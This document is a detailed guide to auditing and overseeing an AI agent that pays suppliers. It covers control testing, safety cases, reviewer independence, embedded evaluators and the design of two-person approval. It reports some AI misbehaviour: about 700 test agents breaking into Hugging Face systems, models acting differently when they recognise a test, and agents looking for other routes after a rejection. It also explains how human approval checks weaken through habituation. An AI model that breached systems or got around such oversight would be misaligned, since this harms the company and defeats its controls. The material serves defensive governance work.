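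A reviewer who tests controls in a quiet week learns little about how they will work at the end of the quarter. Under the European Commission's rules, a trading firm's yearly stress tests must run twice the highest volumes of messages and trades it handled in the previous six months. These tests also cover the firm's controls, including its ability to cancel all unexecuted orders. If the payments agent's busiest day had 3,500 payments (also invented), the equivalent test would use 7,000. The people who approve payments should take part, since they will probably fall behind before the software does.

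A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI's guidelines advise developers to track how often this happens and to set thresholds that block further progress. Reviewers at an ordinary company have few ways to measure it, but they can make test invoices look like real ones and compare the test results with a sample of the agent's live decisions.

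The rule does not work for fraud, because a fraudster does not choose invoices at random. Someone who finds one kind of false invoice that the agent accepts can keep sending it, so a failure rate of 1% in random tests may become close to 100% for that fraudster. A clean random sample is therefore evidence only about honest mistakes. To test for deliberate attacks, the reviewers need specialists who try to defeat the controls, and even if the specialists find no weakness, their result does not give a failure rate.

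### Grading the findings, reporting and checking repairs

Reviewers should grade a finding by the harm it could allow and by what else would prevent that harm, not by how easy the finding is to fix. The invented company uses four grades.

| Grade (invented) | Meaning | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Serious harm could happen now, and no other working control would prevent it | The agent stops doing that work until the repair passes a new test |
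| High | Serious harm could happen if one other control failed | Repair within 30 days |
| Moderate | The harm would be limited, or several controls would have to fail | Repair within 90 days |
| Low | The record or procedure is wrong, with little prospect of harm | Repair at the next update |

Reviewers should grade the findings together as well as separately. The agent can change the account on file, and two-person approval of the first payment to a new account sometimes fails. Either problem alone would be a high finding. Together, they could let a wrong account receive money with only one person's approval, so the reviewers grade the pair critical. The approval failed in 2 of 25 cases (8%), but the sample is too small to rule out a true rate as high as 23%.

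The operating team should see the draft and correct any factual errors. It may dispute a grade, but the reviewers decide, and the report includes the team's objection. For each finding, the report gives the evidence, the grade, the person responsible for the repair and the deadline. It also states the version reviewed, the exclusions, the number of tests and any tests the reviewers could not run. The conclusion should state the remaining risk that the board has to decide about, as in "We found no wrong payments in 300 randomly chosen invoices, which leaves a possible failure rate of up to about 1%", because "the agent is safe" claims too much.

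A finding stays open until a reviewer has tested the repair, even if the engineers say they have fixed it. In the invented company, the engineers issue a new, read-only credential for purchase orders. The reviewers export its permissions, try to edit an order with it, and then try the old credential, which still works because nobody cancelled it. The agent no longer uses the old credential, but anyone with a copy could. The reviewers keep the finding open until the engineers cancel the old credential, and then check that the agent can still do its ordinary work.

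### Two existing models for such reviews

Regulators have long dealt with software that acts quickly and with other people's money. European rules for algorithmic trading and US guidance on bank models both describe regular reviews, but they differ greatly in legal force and detail.

Under the European Commission's regulation, an investment firm that trades by algorithm must annually assess and validate its trading systems, its algorithms and its arrangements for approving them. The firm's risk management function writes a validation report with help from technical staff and tells the compliance function about any deficiencies. If the firm has an internal audit function, it audits the report. Senior management must approve the report, and the firm must then remedy the deficiencies. These duties apply to algorithms the firm bought as well as those it built.

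The regulation also requires controls outside the yearly review. Before a firm deploys or substantially updates an algorithm, a person chosen by senior management must authorise it. The firm must also set limits in advance on the price, value and number of orders. Someone must review each material change to the live system before it is made, and larger changes need a deeper review. A company could use the same approach for a new agent by starting with low limits and close monitoring, which would also give its reviewers real logs to examine.

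This is still largely a self-assessment, because both the people who write the report and those who audit it work for the firm. The regulation partly makes up for this by requiring risk and compliance staff to have enough knowledge of algorithmic trading, and enough authority, to challenge the staff who run it.

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bank regulator, issued SR 11-7, the guidance American banks relied on for the next 15 years. The agencies expected banks to have each model validated by people with a degree of independence from its development and use. On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7, as the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced. The Federal Reserve calls the new guidance SR 26-2.

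The new guidance separates validating a model's "conceptual soundness" from analysing its outcomes, which roughly matches the two questions about design and operation. It also covers how to validate vendor products. But it sets no enforceable standards, and the OCC states that regulators will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

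The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, on the grounds that both are new and changing rapidly. It excludes fixed rules too, unless they are based on statistical, economic or financial theory. If a bank ran the payments agent, the guidance would therefore cover neither the agent nor the program that checks its payments. American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* concludes that banks must answer many of the questions about agentic AI themselves. The agencies said in April that they would soon ask for information on banks' use of AI, including agents. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned.

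| | EU algorithmic-trading rules | US bank guidance of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding on investment firms | None |
| Timing | Yearly, with further checks before major changes | Depends on the bank's risks |
| Main checks | Systems, algorithms, approvals, compliance and performance under stress | Soundness of the concept, and outcomes |
| Covers a supplier-payments agent? | No | No |

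The invented company can borrow from both. The trading rules are the better model for procedure because they specify who writes the report, who audits it, who approves it and how deficiencies must be handled. If the agent changes every month, a yearly review is too infrequent, so the rule on reviewing each material change matters at least as much as the yearly report. Neither document shows how many failures such reviews prevent.

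### Safety cases

A safety case directly addresses whether the controls are sufficient when taken together, which a long list of test results can leave unclear to a board. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The method comes from safety-critical industries.

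The writer starts with a claim about the whole system, divides it into smaller claims that would together make it true, and attaches evidence to each. The reviewer then looks for anything that would defeat a claim. The invented company might claim that the agent cannot send money to a wrongly changed bank account unless two people have missed the error.

| Smaller claim (invented) | Evidence | What would defeat it |
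|---|---|---|
| The program holds the first payment to every changed account | Results of forbidden requests | Another route to the bank |
| Two different people approve that payment | Approval records matched to staff | Both approvals from one login |
| Approvers can recognise a false change | A trial with planted false changes | Approvers who accept most of them |

The main claim holds only if all three smaller claims hold. The reviewers found two cases in which both approvals came from one login, so the main claim fails, however good the other evidence is. On a checklist, the same defect could have appeared as one failed item out of 50.

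The people who write the company's argument usually want the system to go ahead, so they may choose claims they can prove. They may also leave out a danger that never occurred to them. Reviewers should therefore write their own list of ways the agent could cause harm before they read the argument.

AI developers have only recently taken up the idea of safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most advanced models should be able to explain why they consider their systems safe enough, but did not extend this to companies that build products on those models. On 28 September 2026, after several incidents involving its agents, OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally amounting to a safety case, before continuing any frontier training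 run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it would be to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

The proposal covers technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of incidents. It also asks for written dissents, approval by senior leaders, audits and an account of the remaining risks, according to the blogger thezvi's outline in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The dissents are "pre-mortems", in which people assume a project has failed and explain why. Any company could easily add one to its review. thezvi welcomes the list but does not think completing all of it would be enough of a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI, and he is uneasy that it relies on listing risks.

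OpenAI describes its own practice in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026). It says that it has introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage of development or release. It also says that an internal advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board may examine these decisions, but it does not promise that they always will.

Even a complete safety case from a developer would not cover the payments agent. The Indian Express points out that OpenAI's September guidelines apply only to training. No developer knows which suppliers the invented company pays or who can change their bank details, so the company has to make that part of the safety case itself, and its reviewers have to test it.

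## Judging whether a reviewer is independent enough

Reviewers who hoped for another contract from the finance director might have graded the invented company's critical findings as high instead. That would have let the payments agent keep changing bank details during the repairs, and the report could have looked just as thorough. A board therefore needs to judge the reviewers before it relies on their conclusions.

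### Tests of independence

| Test | What to ask | A warning sign at the invented company |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment and pay | Who chose the reviewers, and whose budget pays them? | The head of accounts payable, who owns the agent, hires them |
| Dismissal | Who can end the review or refuse to renew the contract? | The finance director can cancel it after seeing a draft |
| Earlier work | Did the reviewers design or advise on the controls? | They wrote the program that checks payments |
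| Access | Can they reach staff, logs and the model directly? | The engineers choose which logs to hand over |
| Publication | Who can cut or withhold the report? | The board sees only the operating team's summary |
| Competence | Have they tested this kind of system before? | They know accounting but have never tested an agent |

A good result on one test does not make up for a bad one on another. An outsider with no stake in the agent will find little if the engineers select the evidence, and a skilled tester is of little use if the operating team rewrites the report. For publication, most companies need only send the full report to the board, with any cuts marked, rather than release it to the public.

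*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls for independent assessors in its control CA-2(1). They should be free from "any perceived or actual conflicts of interest" in the system's development, operation or management, or in the verdict on its controls. They may not assess their own work, act as the organisation's managers or employees, become its advocates, or have a mutual or conflicting interest with it. Because perceived conflicts count, a reviewer who owns shares in the supplier fails this test even if the shares never affect a finding.

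The ban on acting as employees is better read as a ban on working for the people under review. It can't exclude everyone on the payroll, because NIST accepts assessors from inside the organisation as well as contractors. A contractor may be independent enough if, for example, the system's owners take no direct part in the contracting. In a small organisation, where the only available assessors may work for the system's owner, NIST allows a separate team of experts to check the assessors' results for completeness, accuracy and reliability.

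The official who authorises the system also decides how much independence its review needs, based on the risk. This is a weak point if that official is impatient to launch. In the invented company, the board's audit committee should make the decision instead.

CA-2(1) does not set tests for access, competence or publication. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, covers all three in its criteria for outside evaluators. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence among the criteria, and the independence criterion excludes anyone who holds shares in the company or depends on it financially or operationally. Anthropic also wants evaluators to have access to training and safeguards and to be free to publish, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic still chooses the evaluators, so its criteria do not meet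 the appointment test.

### Five kinds of reviewer

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a company for weeks or months with almost as much access as an employee. The other common choices of reviewer are a separate internal team, internal audit, a paid outside firm and a government institute.

| Reviewer | What it can see | What might bias it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate internal team | Nearly everything, including why colleagues made each choice | Shared managers, bonuses and launch dates |
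| Internal audit | Whatever the audit committee authorises | Earlier advice on the controls, or careers that depend on the company |
| Paid outside firm | What the contract covers | Hope of renewal, or other services it sells to the company |
| Embedded evaluator | Daily work, drafts and internal systems | Friendship with the staff, and fear of losing access |
| Government institute | What a company shares, or what the law compels | Political priorities, and a need for goodwill where access is voluntary |

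The reviewers who can see the most of a system usually have the most reasons to be lenient. Outside reviewers have often seen only the model, and only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because serious harm can occur while a developer uses a model internally, and too narrow, because much of the risk depends on the procedures around the model. Apollo is an evaluator and would gain work if developers embedded outside evaluators. OpenAI says it has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, which partly answers the objection about timing but not the one about procedures.

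The same problem can arise with a payments agent. A review firm that arrives a week before launch can test the finished controls, but it will have missed the arguments about which checks to leave out. Government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute concentrate on advanced models and are unlikely to examine one company's payments agent.

For the invented company, internal audit should lead the review and an outside firm should attempt the deliberate attacks. The audit committee signs the firm's contract, and only the committee can end it. The firm sells nothing else to the company and sends its full report to the board. This arrangement costs less than an embedded evaluator, and it prevents anyone who wants the agent launched from hiring or dismissing the firm.

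### The METR and Redwood review

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems at Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) announced that its Safety and Security Committee would oversee a review with outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, for a separate analysis of how the agents had behaved.

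METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an unusually full account of the terms of the investigation. On 29 July the parties agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. OpenAI also set the period to be covered, 26 June to 13 July, although nearly all the records the researchers read came from 7 July or later. Three researchers expected to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at about $400,000.

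The reviewers received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated, and had to request data because they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

The extra visits greatly improved the review. After the first visit, the researchers had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected. To see how much was missing, they drew 100 messages at random and searched for the agents that had written them. They could trace only three of the 15 messages related to the attack. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, including some the researchers already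 had. In a new sample of 100 messages, the researchers traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and nearly all the rest to a likely author.

If the review had ended after two days as planned, it would have rested on less than a third of the evidence. On 3 August, the researchers had asked for broader data, but OpenAI initially chose to proceed without it because collecting it would take too long. OpenAI deserves credit for changing its mind, but nothing obliged it to.

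The review also found that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack, while earlier public accounts had put the number at one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

The agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. The researchers' work informed OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, but they did not see the report before publication or verify its claims. They also could not rule out that some of the records had been tampered with.

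They also had far too much to read, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. Those agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and METR admits that it might not have detected deliberate deception. A company would run a similar risk if its reviewers used the payments agent's own model to read that agent's logs.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. METR stands by its findings, but it also wrote that it needs good relations with AI companies, and that its wish not to discourage them from inviting investigators had affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction. This shows that refusing a fee removes only one source of bias, because reviewers who rely on invitations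 can still lose them.

By the tests above, the researchers did well on earlier work and competence, and less well on access and publication. Their report is good evidence of what the agents did, but it is not a control review because it did not test whether the safeguards work. According to The Decoder, METR has said that a fuller investigation, which could take weeks or months, would look for root causes and assess whether the planned countermeasures address them.

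### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators access like that of employees, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Later that month, President Trump presented the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with large AI companies. It encourages them to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). CNBC found that it was still undecided who would pay, how much access evaluators would have and whom they would report to.

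An auditor normally checks a company against a standard, while an evaluator may only test a model. A company could therefore meet a requirement for an "evaluator" without anyone examining its internal controls.

Both companies have since made a start. The table compares METR's work at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI. Clubic describes METR's work, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi (Mowshowitz, 2026), describes Apollo's.

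| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk evaluators, but without customer data, lawyers' advice or model architecture | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and researchers |
| Cuts to the report | Only in narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
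| If the evaluator objects | It can say publicly that the cuts are excessive | It can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions |

Earlier in the year, evaluators had less freedom to publish. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and the terms of the July investigation were similar. Clubic reports that Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions. METR also does not share the embedded team's work with colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

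OpenAI also signed agreements with METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR's first task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, where it can set its own priorities. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, so Mowshowitz thinks its role looks more like contract work than assessment. He welcomes the four choices but argues that access based on what each assessment needs falls short of Altman's promise. OpenAI presents the agreements as fulfilling the accord, which asks for less than Altman promised.

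Access to staff may be the hardest part to guarantee. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. In October, CNBC reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and an evaluator will learn little from people who fear for their jobs, even if it can interview anyone.

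Team size is another limit. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it accepts that the comparison is imperfect. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replied that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company and would spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack resources or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

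An ordinary company can copy the better terms at little cost. Its contract with a reviewer can list in advance what the company may remove from the report, and let the reviewer say that something is missing. The company can also tell staff in writing that nobody will punish them for answering the reviewer's questions honestly.

### Whether the law should require audits

State legislators have also considered outside checks on AI. Illinois's SB 315 concerns audits of AI developers. The 2025 version of California's AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state. An early version of California's SB 813, also from 2025, would let the state designate private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would gain some protection from lawsuits. Bills can change, so it is worth checking the current text and status of each before relying on it.

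The main argument for compulsory audits is that voluntary ones depend on the consent of the company under review. OpenAI could set the dates of the July investigation and could have declined to invite the researchers back. A company with more to hide could choose not to invite anyone. Critics told CNBC that letting AI companies write the rules is like asking the biggest banks to prevent a financial crisis. A legal right of entry would also relieve the pressure METR described, because reviewers would no longer need to stay on good terms with a company to keep their access.

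The July investigation used about $400,000 of computing credit in six days, not counting the researchers' salaries. Few small companies could afford anything similar. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that "the problem, as always, is money", because evaluators need a viable business model. A legal requirement does not solve this. A compulsory audit, like a voluntary one, fails the test of appointment if the company chooses and pays its own auditor. A regulator could remove that conflict of interest by collecting a fee from every company and assigning the auditors itself, but the audits would still be expensive.

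Anthropic points out that some safety information could help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets. This is a good reason to limit what auditors publish, but a weaker reason to limit what they see. Auditors can still leak secrets, and the risk grows when they also work for competitors, so Anthropic generally withholds its model architecture from them.

For the most advanced models, the strongest objection to mandatory audits is that there are too few qualified auditors. METR carried out the July investigation, has a team inside Anthropic and has agreed to assess OpenAI. If a law suddenly required many such audits, the same few organisations would have to take on more work than they could do well, or less competent ones would take the work and might do little more than complete checklists. Legislators could start with the largest developers and extend the requirement to others as more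 auditors become qualified.

The shortage matters less for companies that only use agents. Many IT auditors already do most of the work involved in reviewing the payments agent, and they would need specialist help mainly with deliberate attacks and the model's judgement.

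## Designing two-person approval of an agent's actions

When the reviewers tested the invented company's two-person rule, 2 of 25 payments went ahead with both approvals from one login, because the software counted approvals without checking that they came from two people. Besides requiring that check, the rule has to cover the right actions and prevent changes to a payment after approval.

NIST calls dual approval "dual authorization" or two-person control. Under its control AC-3(2), organisations enforce it for the privileged commands or other actions they choose. NIST presents it as protection against insiders, since a dishonest employee would need a partner. With an AI agent, the two people also check the agent's work. The agent does not count as one of the two, so if it proposes a payment and one manager approves, only one person has made a decision.

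### Choosing which actions need two people

Two-person approval suits actions that a company cannot reverse, actions above a set limit, and any change to the agent's own permissions. The fictional company requires it in all three cases.

| Action | When two people must approve (invented) | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| First payment to a new or changed bank account | Always | The company may not recover the money |
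| Large payment | Above €8,000 | One mistake costs more |
| Series of payments to one supplier | When the seven-day total passes that supplier's limit | Small payments can add up to a large one |
| Change to the agent's permissions, limits or tools | Always | It can weaken every other rule |

The first three rules apply to about 60 payments a day, or 3% of the agent's 2,000. The agent's power to change suppliers' bank details is suspended because of the reviewers' critical finding. If that power is restored, each change will also need two approvals.

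Approval has to come before any irreversible action. The Stanford Law School commentary criticises checkpoints that bring in a person only after an agent has made a certain number of calls or worked alone for a certain time, because the agent may already have made the important decisions by then.

To choose a limit, the finance team can sort the last quarter's payments by size and count how many would need approval under each possible limit. A lower limit covers more bad payments but gives the approvers more to read. Some coding agents use a boundary instead of an amount. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes tools that let every action inside a sandbox proceed and ask a person only when an action would reach outside it. The rule on new and changed accounts is similar, because payments to long-standing accounts need no approval unless they are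 large.

Changes to permissions are rare, but they matter more than any single payment. If someone raised the approval threshold from €8,000 to the agent's own payment limit of €10,000, none of the agent's payments would be large enough to trigger approval. NIST's control CM-5(4), reproduced in Cloudaware's *CM-5(4) Access Restrictions for Change*, requires dual authorisation for changes to the system components and information that the organisation specifies. The finance director alone could previously change the payments agent's limits, but a member of the risk team must now also approve each change, including changes to the thresholds and the list of approvers.

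A "don't ask again" button also changes an agent's permissions, although it looks like an ordinary approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that the coding tools Copilot CLI and Codex distinguish a single approval from permission that lasts for a session or longer. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 62% of users of its coding agent had either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which give direct instructions to the computer. The invented company leaves the button off its approval screen.

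### One request from start to finish

In this invented example, the agent proposes to pay €9,200 to a supplier that changed its bank account six days earlier. The payment triggers two of the company's approval rules, so the agent can only submit it for approval.

The approval software then freezes the request. It records the supplier, amount, currency, bank account and invoice, adds a single-use number, and calculates a fingerprint from the whole record. If anyone changed one digit of the account number, the fingerprint would no longer match. Some toolkits for building agents, such as LangChain, let a reviewer edit a request as well as approve or reject it, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*. An edited request is a new action, so the company's software gives it a new fingerprint and sends it to both approvers again.

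Both approvers receive the request at the same time, and neither can see the other's decision until both have decided. The screen shows that €9,200 will go to an account that replaced the supplier's old one six days ago, and that the company may be unable to get the money back. This is more useful than the technical instruction the agent submitted. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found uninformative approval prompts in 31 of them, which showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should also show whether the user can recover from an action.

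The software writes the description from the frozen record and keeps the agent's own explanation on a separate page, because a persuasive explanation can lead a reviewer to the wrong decision. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a second model that approves or blocks the coding agent's actions. Anthropic hides the agent's messages and tool results from this model, which performed worse on a test of overreaching actions when it could see them. Human reviewers may respond differently, so this result is only a hint about how to design their screen.

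The approvers also need evidence that did not come through the agent. If both read the same forged letter about a supplier's new bank account, they will probably make the same mistake. One of them therefore phones the supplier on the number in the original contract, while the other asks the bank to confirm the account holder's name. Either check could reveal that the account belongs to someone else.

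Each approval is a signed record that contains the fingerprint, the approver's identity and an expiry time four hours later. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Fernández-Fernández, 2026) proposes a more elaborate version, which ties an authorisation to one agent, one concrete request, the context and the policy that allows it. This is meant to prevent anyone from reusing an old authorisation. The proof of concept covers only parts of the proposal and relies on cryptography that can keep some details private. Ordinary digital signatures would be enough for the payments agent.

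The receiving system checks both approvals before it pays. That system is the bank, if the bank can check them. Otherwise it is a payment gateway that holds the only credential the bank accepts. It confirms that:

- two different people approved, and both had the right to
- both approvals match the fingerprint of the payment it is about to make
- neither approval has expired, and nobody has used either of them before
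- the supplier's bank account and the agent's limits are still the same as when the people approved.

The last check before an action is carried out is easy to forget. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives the example of a trading order that has been authorised and is waiting in a queue when new evidence lowers the agent's trading limit. A program that treats the order as already approved would send it anyway. In Shajari's design, each state of the agent's authority has a number. The order carries number 41, but the current number is 42, so the program that guards the final step refuses it. Shajari tested the design only with a simulated broker, but the problem could arise wherever an action is delayed after approval.

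If either person rejects the request, the payment does not go ahead. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that the agent may then look for another way to finish its task. This is helpful if the person objected to a detail, but unwelcome if they objected to the purpose. The invented company's screen therefore offers two kinds of rejection. "Wrong details" lets the agent submit a corrected request. "Do not pay this invoice" blocks every payment for that invoice until a person lifts the block.

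A corrected request goes back to the same two people. If the agent could try a new pair each time, it would eventually find one that made a mistake. If each pair has a 4% chance of approving a bad request, the chance that at least one of five separate pairs approves it is 1 − 0.96⁵, or about 18%.

### Who may not approve

NIST's control AC-5, on separation of duties, asks organisations to write down which duties different people must hold and then to set their access rights to match. In the invented company, the following people may not approve a payment:

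- anyone who ordered the goods or entered the supplier's details
- anyone with a personal interest in the supplier
- the engineers who maintain the agent or the approval software
- anyone who can edit the approval logs.

The last exclusion resembles an example in AC-5, where NIST says that security staff who administer access should not also administer audit functions. AC-5 also warns that violations can span several systems. If an employee adds a supplier in the purchasing system and approves its first payment in the finance system, neither system would show anything wrong, so the approval software has to compare records from both.

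The two approvers should not be a manager and someone who reports to that manager, because the junior person may find it hard to disagree. The software should also match each login to a person on the staff list, so that someone with two accounts counts as only one approver.

Some actions need an approver with a particular role. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which applies AC-3(2) to protecting AI models, requires a designated custodian to be one of the approvers for operations on a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training). It also suggests enforcing this rule through split knowledge, where each person holds part of a secret and neither part works alone. For the payments agent, the nearest equivalent to the custodian rule is that someone from the risk team must approve any change to its limits.

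### Absences, emergencies and split payments

If the company named only two approvers and each was at work on 90% of days, both would be there on 81% of days. On the other 19%, nobody could properly approve a payment, and people would be tempted to share a login. With six approvers, at least two would be there on more than 99.9% of days. The real figure would be lower, since holidays and illness tend to affect several people at once.

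A larger group also lets the company rotate the duty, which NIST suggests doing to make collusion harder. If the software picks the pair at random from six people, a dishonest approver who is picked has a one in five chance of being paired with any particular colleague. But more approvers means more accounts for an attacker to steal, so the company should not add everyone in the finance department.

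A request that nobody answers expires, and the payment waits. Silence never counts as approval.

Emergencies need a separate rule. NIST tells organisations to consider the risks of dual authorisation where public or environmental safety depends on an immediate response. Another control, AC-3(10), provides for an override that only certain roles can use, under conditions the organisation has defined. Each use leaves an audit record. A late payment to a supplier will rarely justify an override. The invented company allows one only when a delay would halt its production within a day. The finance director or a named deputy may then approve payments alone, up to a total of €10,000 a day. The software alerts internal audit at once, and a second person checks each payment on the next working day.

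Nobody may use the override to change the agent's permissions. One person can stop the agent without the override, but restarting it takes two people. If managers use the override every week, the company probably has too few approvers or the wrong thresholds.

Splitting a payment can avoid approval without anyone using the override. A supplier owed €15,000 might send two invoices for €7,500, each below the €8,000 threshold. The software therefore totals the payments to each supplier, and to each bank account, over the previous seven days. A daily total would reset at midnight, and a total by supplier alone would miss two suppliers that share an account.

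The company bases each supplier's weekly limit on its payment history, because a single limit for all suppliers would repeatedly send ordinary invoices for approval. For example, a supplier that bills €40,000 a month receives about €9,200 in an average week, which would exceed a limit of €8,000. When a payment takes a supplier's weekly total over the limit, the approvers see every payment in that total, since the latest one may look harmless alone. They can stop only the latest payment, because the earlier ones have already gone out.

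### The two-person rule in EU law

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act contains a two-person rule, but it covers only the high-risk remote biometric identification systems listed in point 1(a) of Annex III, which identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. An organisation that uses one may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it, according to the text reproduced by activeMind.legal. The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

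The non-binding summary on the European Commission's *Article 14* page also limits the rule to remote biometric identification. The duties for high-risk systems in Annex III will apply from 2 December 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

The payments agent does not identify anyone biometrically, so Article 14(5) does not require two people to approve its payments. The article's wording is still a useful model for a company's own rule. The word "separately" rules out a second person who merely signs below the first, and the requirement for competence, training and authority rules out a colleague chosen only because they are available.

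### How much work approval takes and how many errors it misses

If each of the 60 daily requests takes four minutes, each approver in a pair spends four hours a day on them, so the company uses eight hours of staff time. If all 2,000 payments needed approval, a pair would need 133 hours to review one day's payments. The company would need 17 pairs working eight-hour days on nothing else, so it has to choose which payments require approval.

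Suppose each approver misses 20% of bad requests. How many the pair misses depends on whether the second person makes an independent decision. Let *m* be the share that one approver misses and *c* the share of decisions in which the second copies the first. When the second copies, the pair misses everything the first missed. When the second decides independently, the pair misses a request only if both people fail. So:

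*share missed by the pair = c × m + (1 − c) × m²*

| The second approver | Calculation | Bad requests the pair misses |
|---|---|---|
| Always decides independently | 20% × 20% | 4% |
| Copies the first half the time | (50% × 20%) + (50% × 4%) | 12% |
| Always copies the first | 20% | 20% |

If the second approver copies the first half the time, the company pays for two people but gets only half the improvement. Hospitals face the same problem when a second nurse checks a high-risk medicine. The second nurse makes an independent check by calculating the dose from the prescription, but may simply agree with the first nurse's answer after hearing it beforehand.

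Both approvers can make the same error even when neither copies the other. Some false invoices are harder to recognise than others, and both approvers will tend to miss the hard ones. The company should therefore treat 4% as optimistic.

Adding a second approver also blocks more good payments. If each person wrongly rejects 2% of good requests, the pair will block about 4%, or two to three of the 60 each day, and someone has to sort these out with the suppliers.

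### What happens when people approve all day

Studies of coding agents suggest that a 20% miss rate may be far too optimistic. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code approved 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it had reported earlier. A high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped reading, because most requests are harmless. If one request in 200 were bad, a reviewer who caught every bad request would still approve 99.5%.

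Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Only 143, or 13.6%, blocked the command. The share who blocked it was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

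Adding a second person would not make a check this weak reliable. If each approver missed 86.4% of bad requests, two independent approvers would still miss about 75%. At the miss rate seen after 50 prompts, they would miss about 90%. The payments company has 60 requests a day, so one pair handling all of them would pass 50 prompts every afternoon.

The comparison is imperfect because the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, whereas a payment approver has four minutes and a specific list of things to check. Anthropic was also explaining why it had made automatic approval the default, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly.

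A study of real projects points in the same direction, though less dramatically. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covered 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents, done by 400 repeat reviewers over about seven months. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the code in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the latest tenth, while their average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

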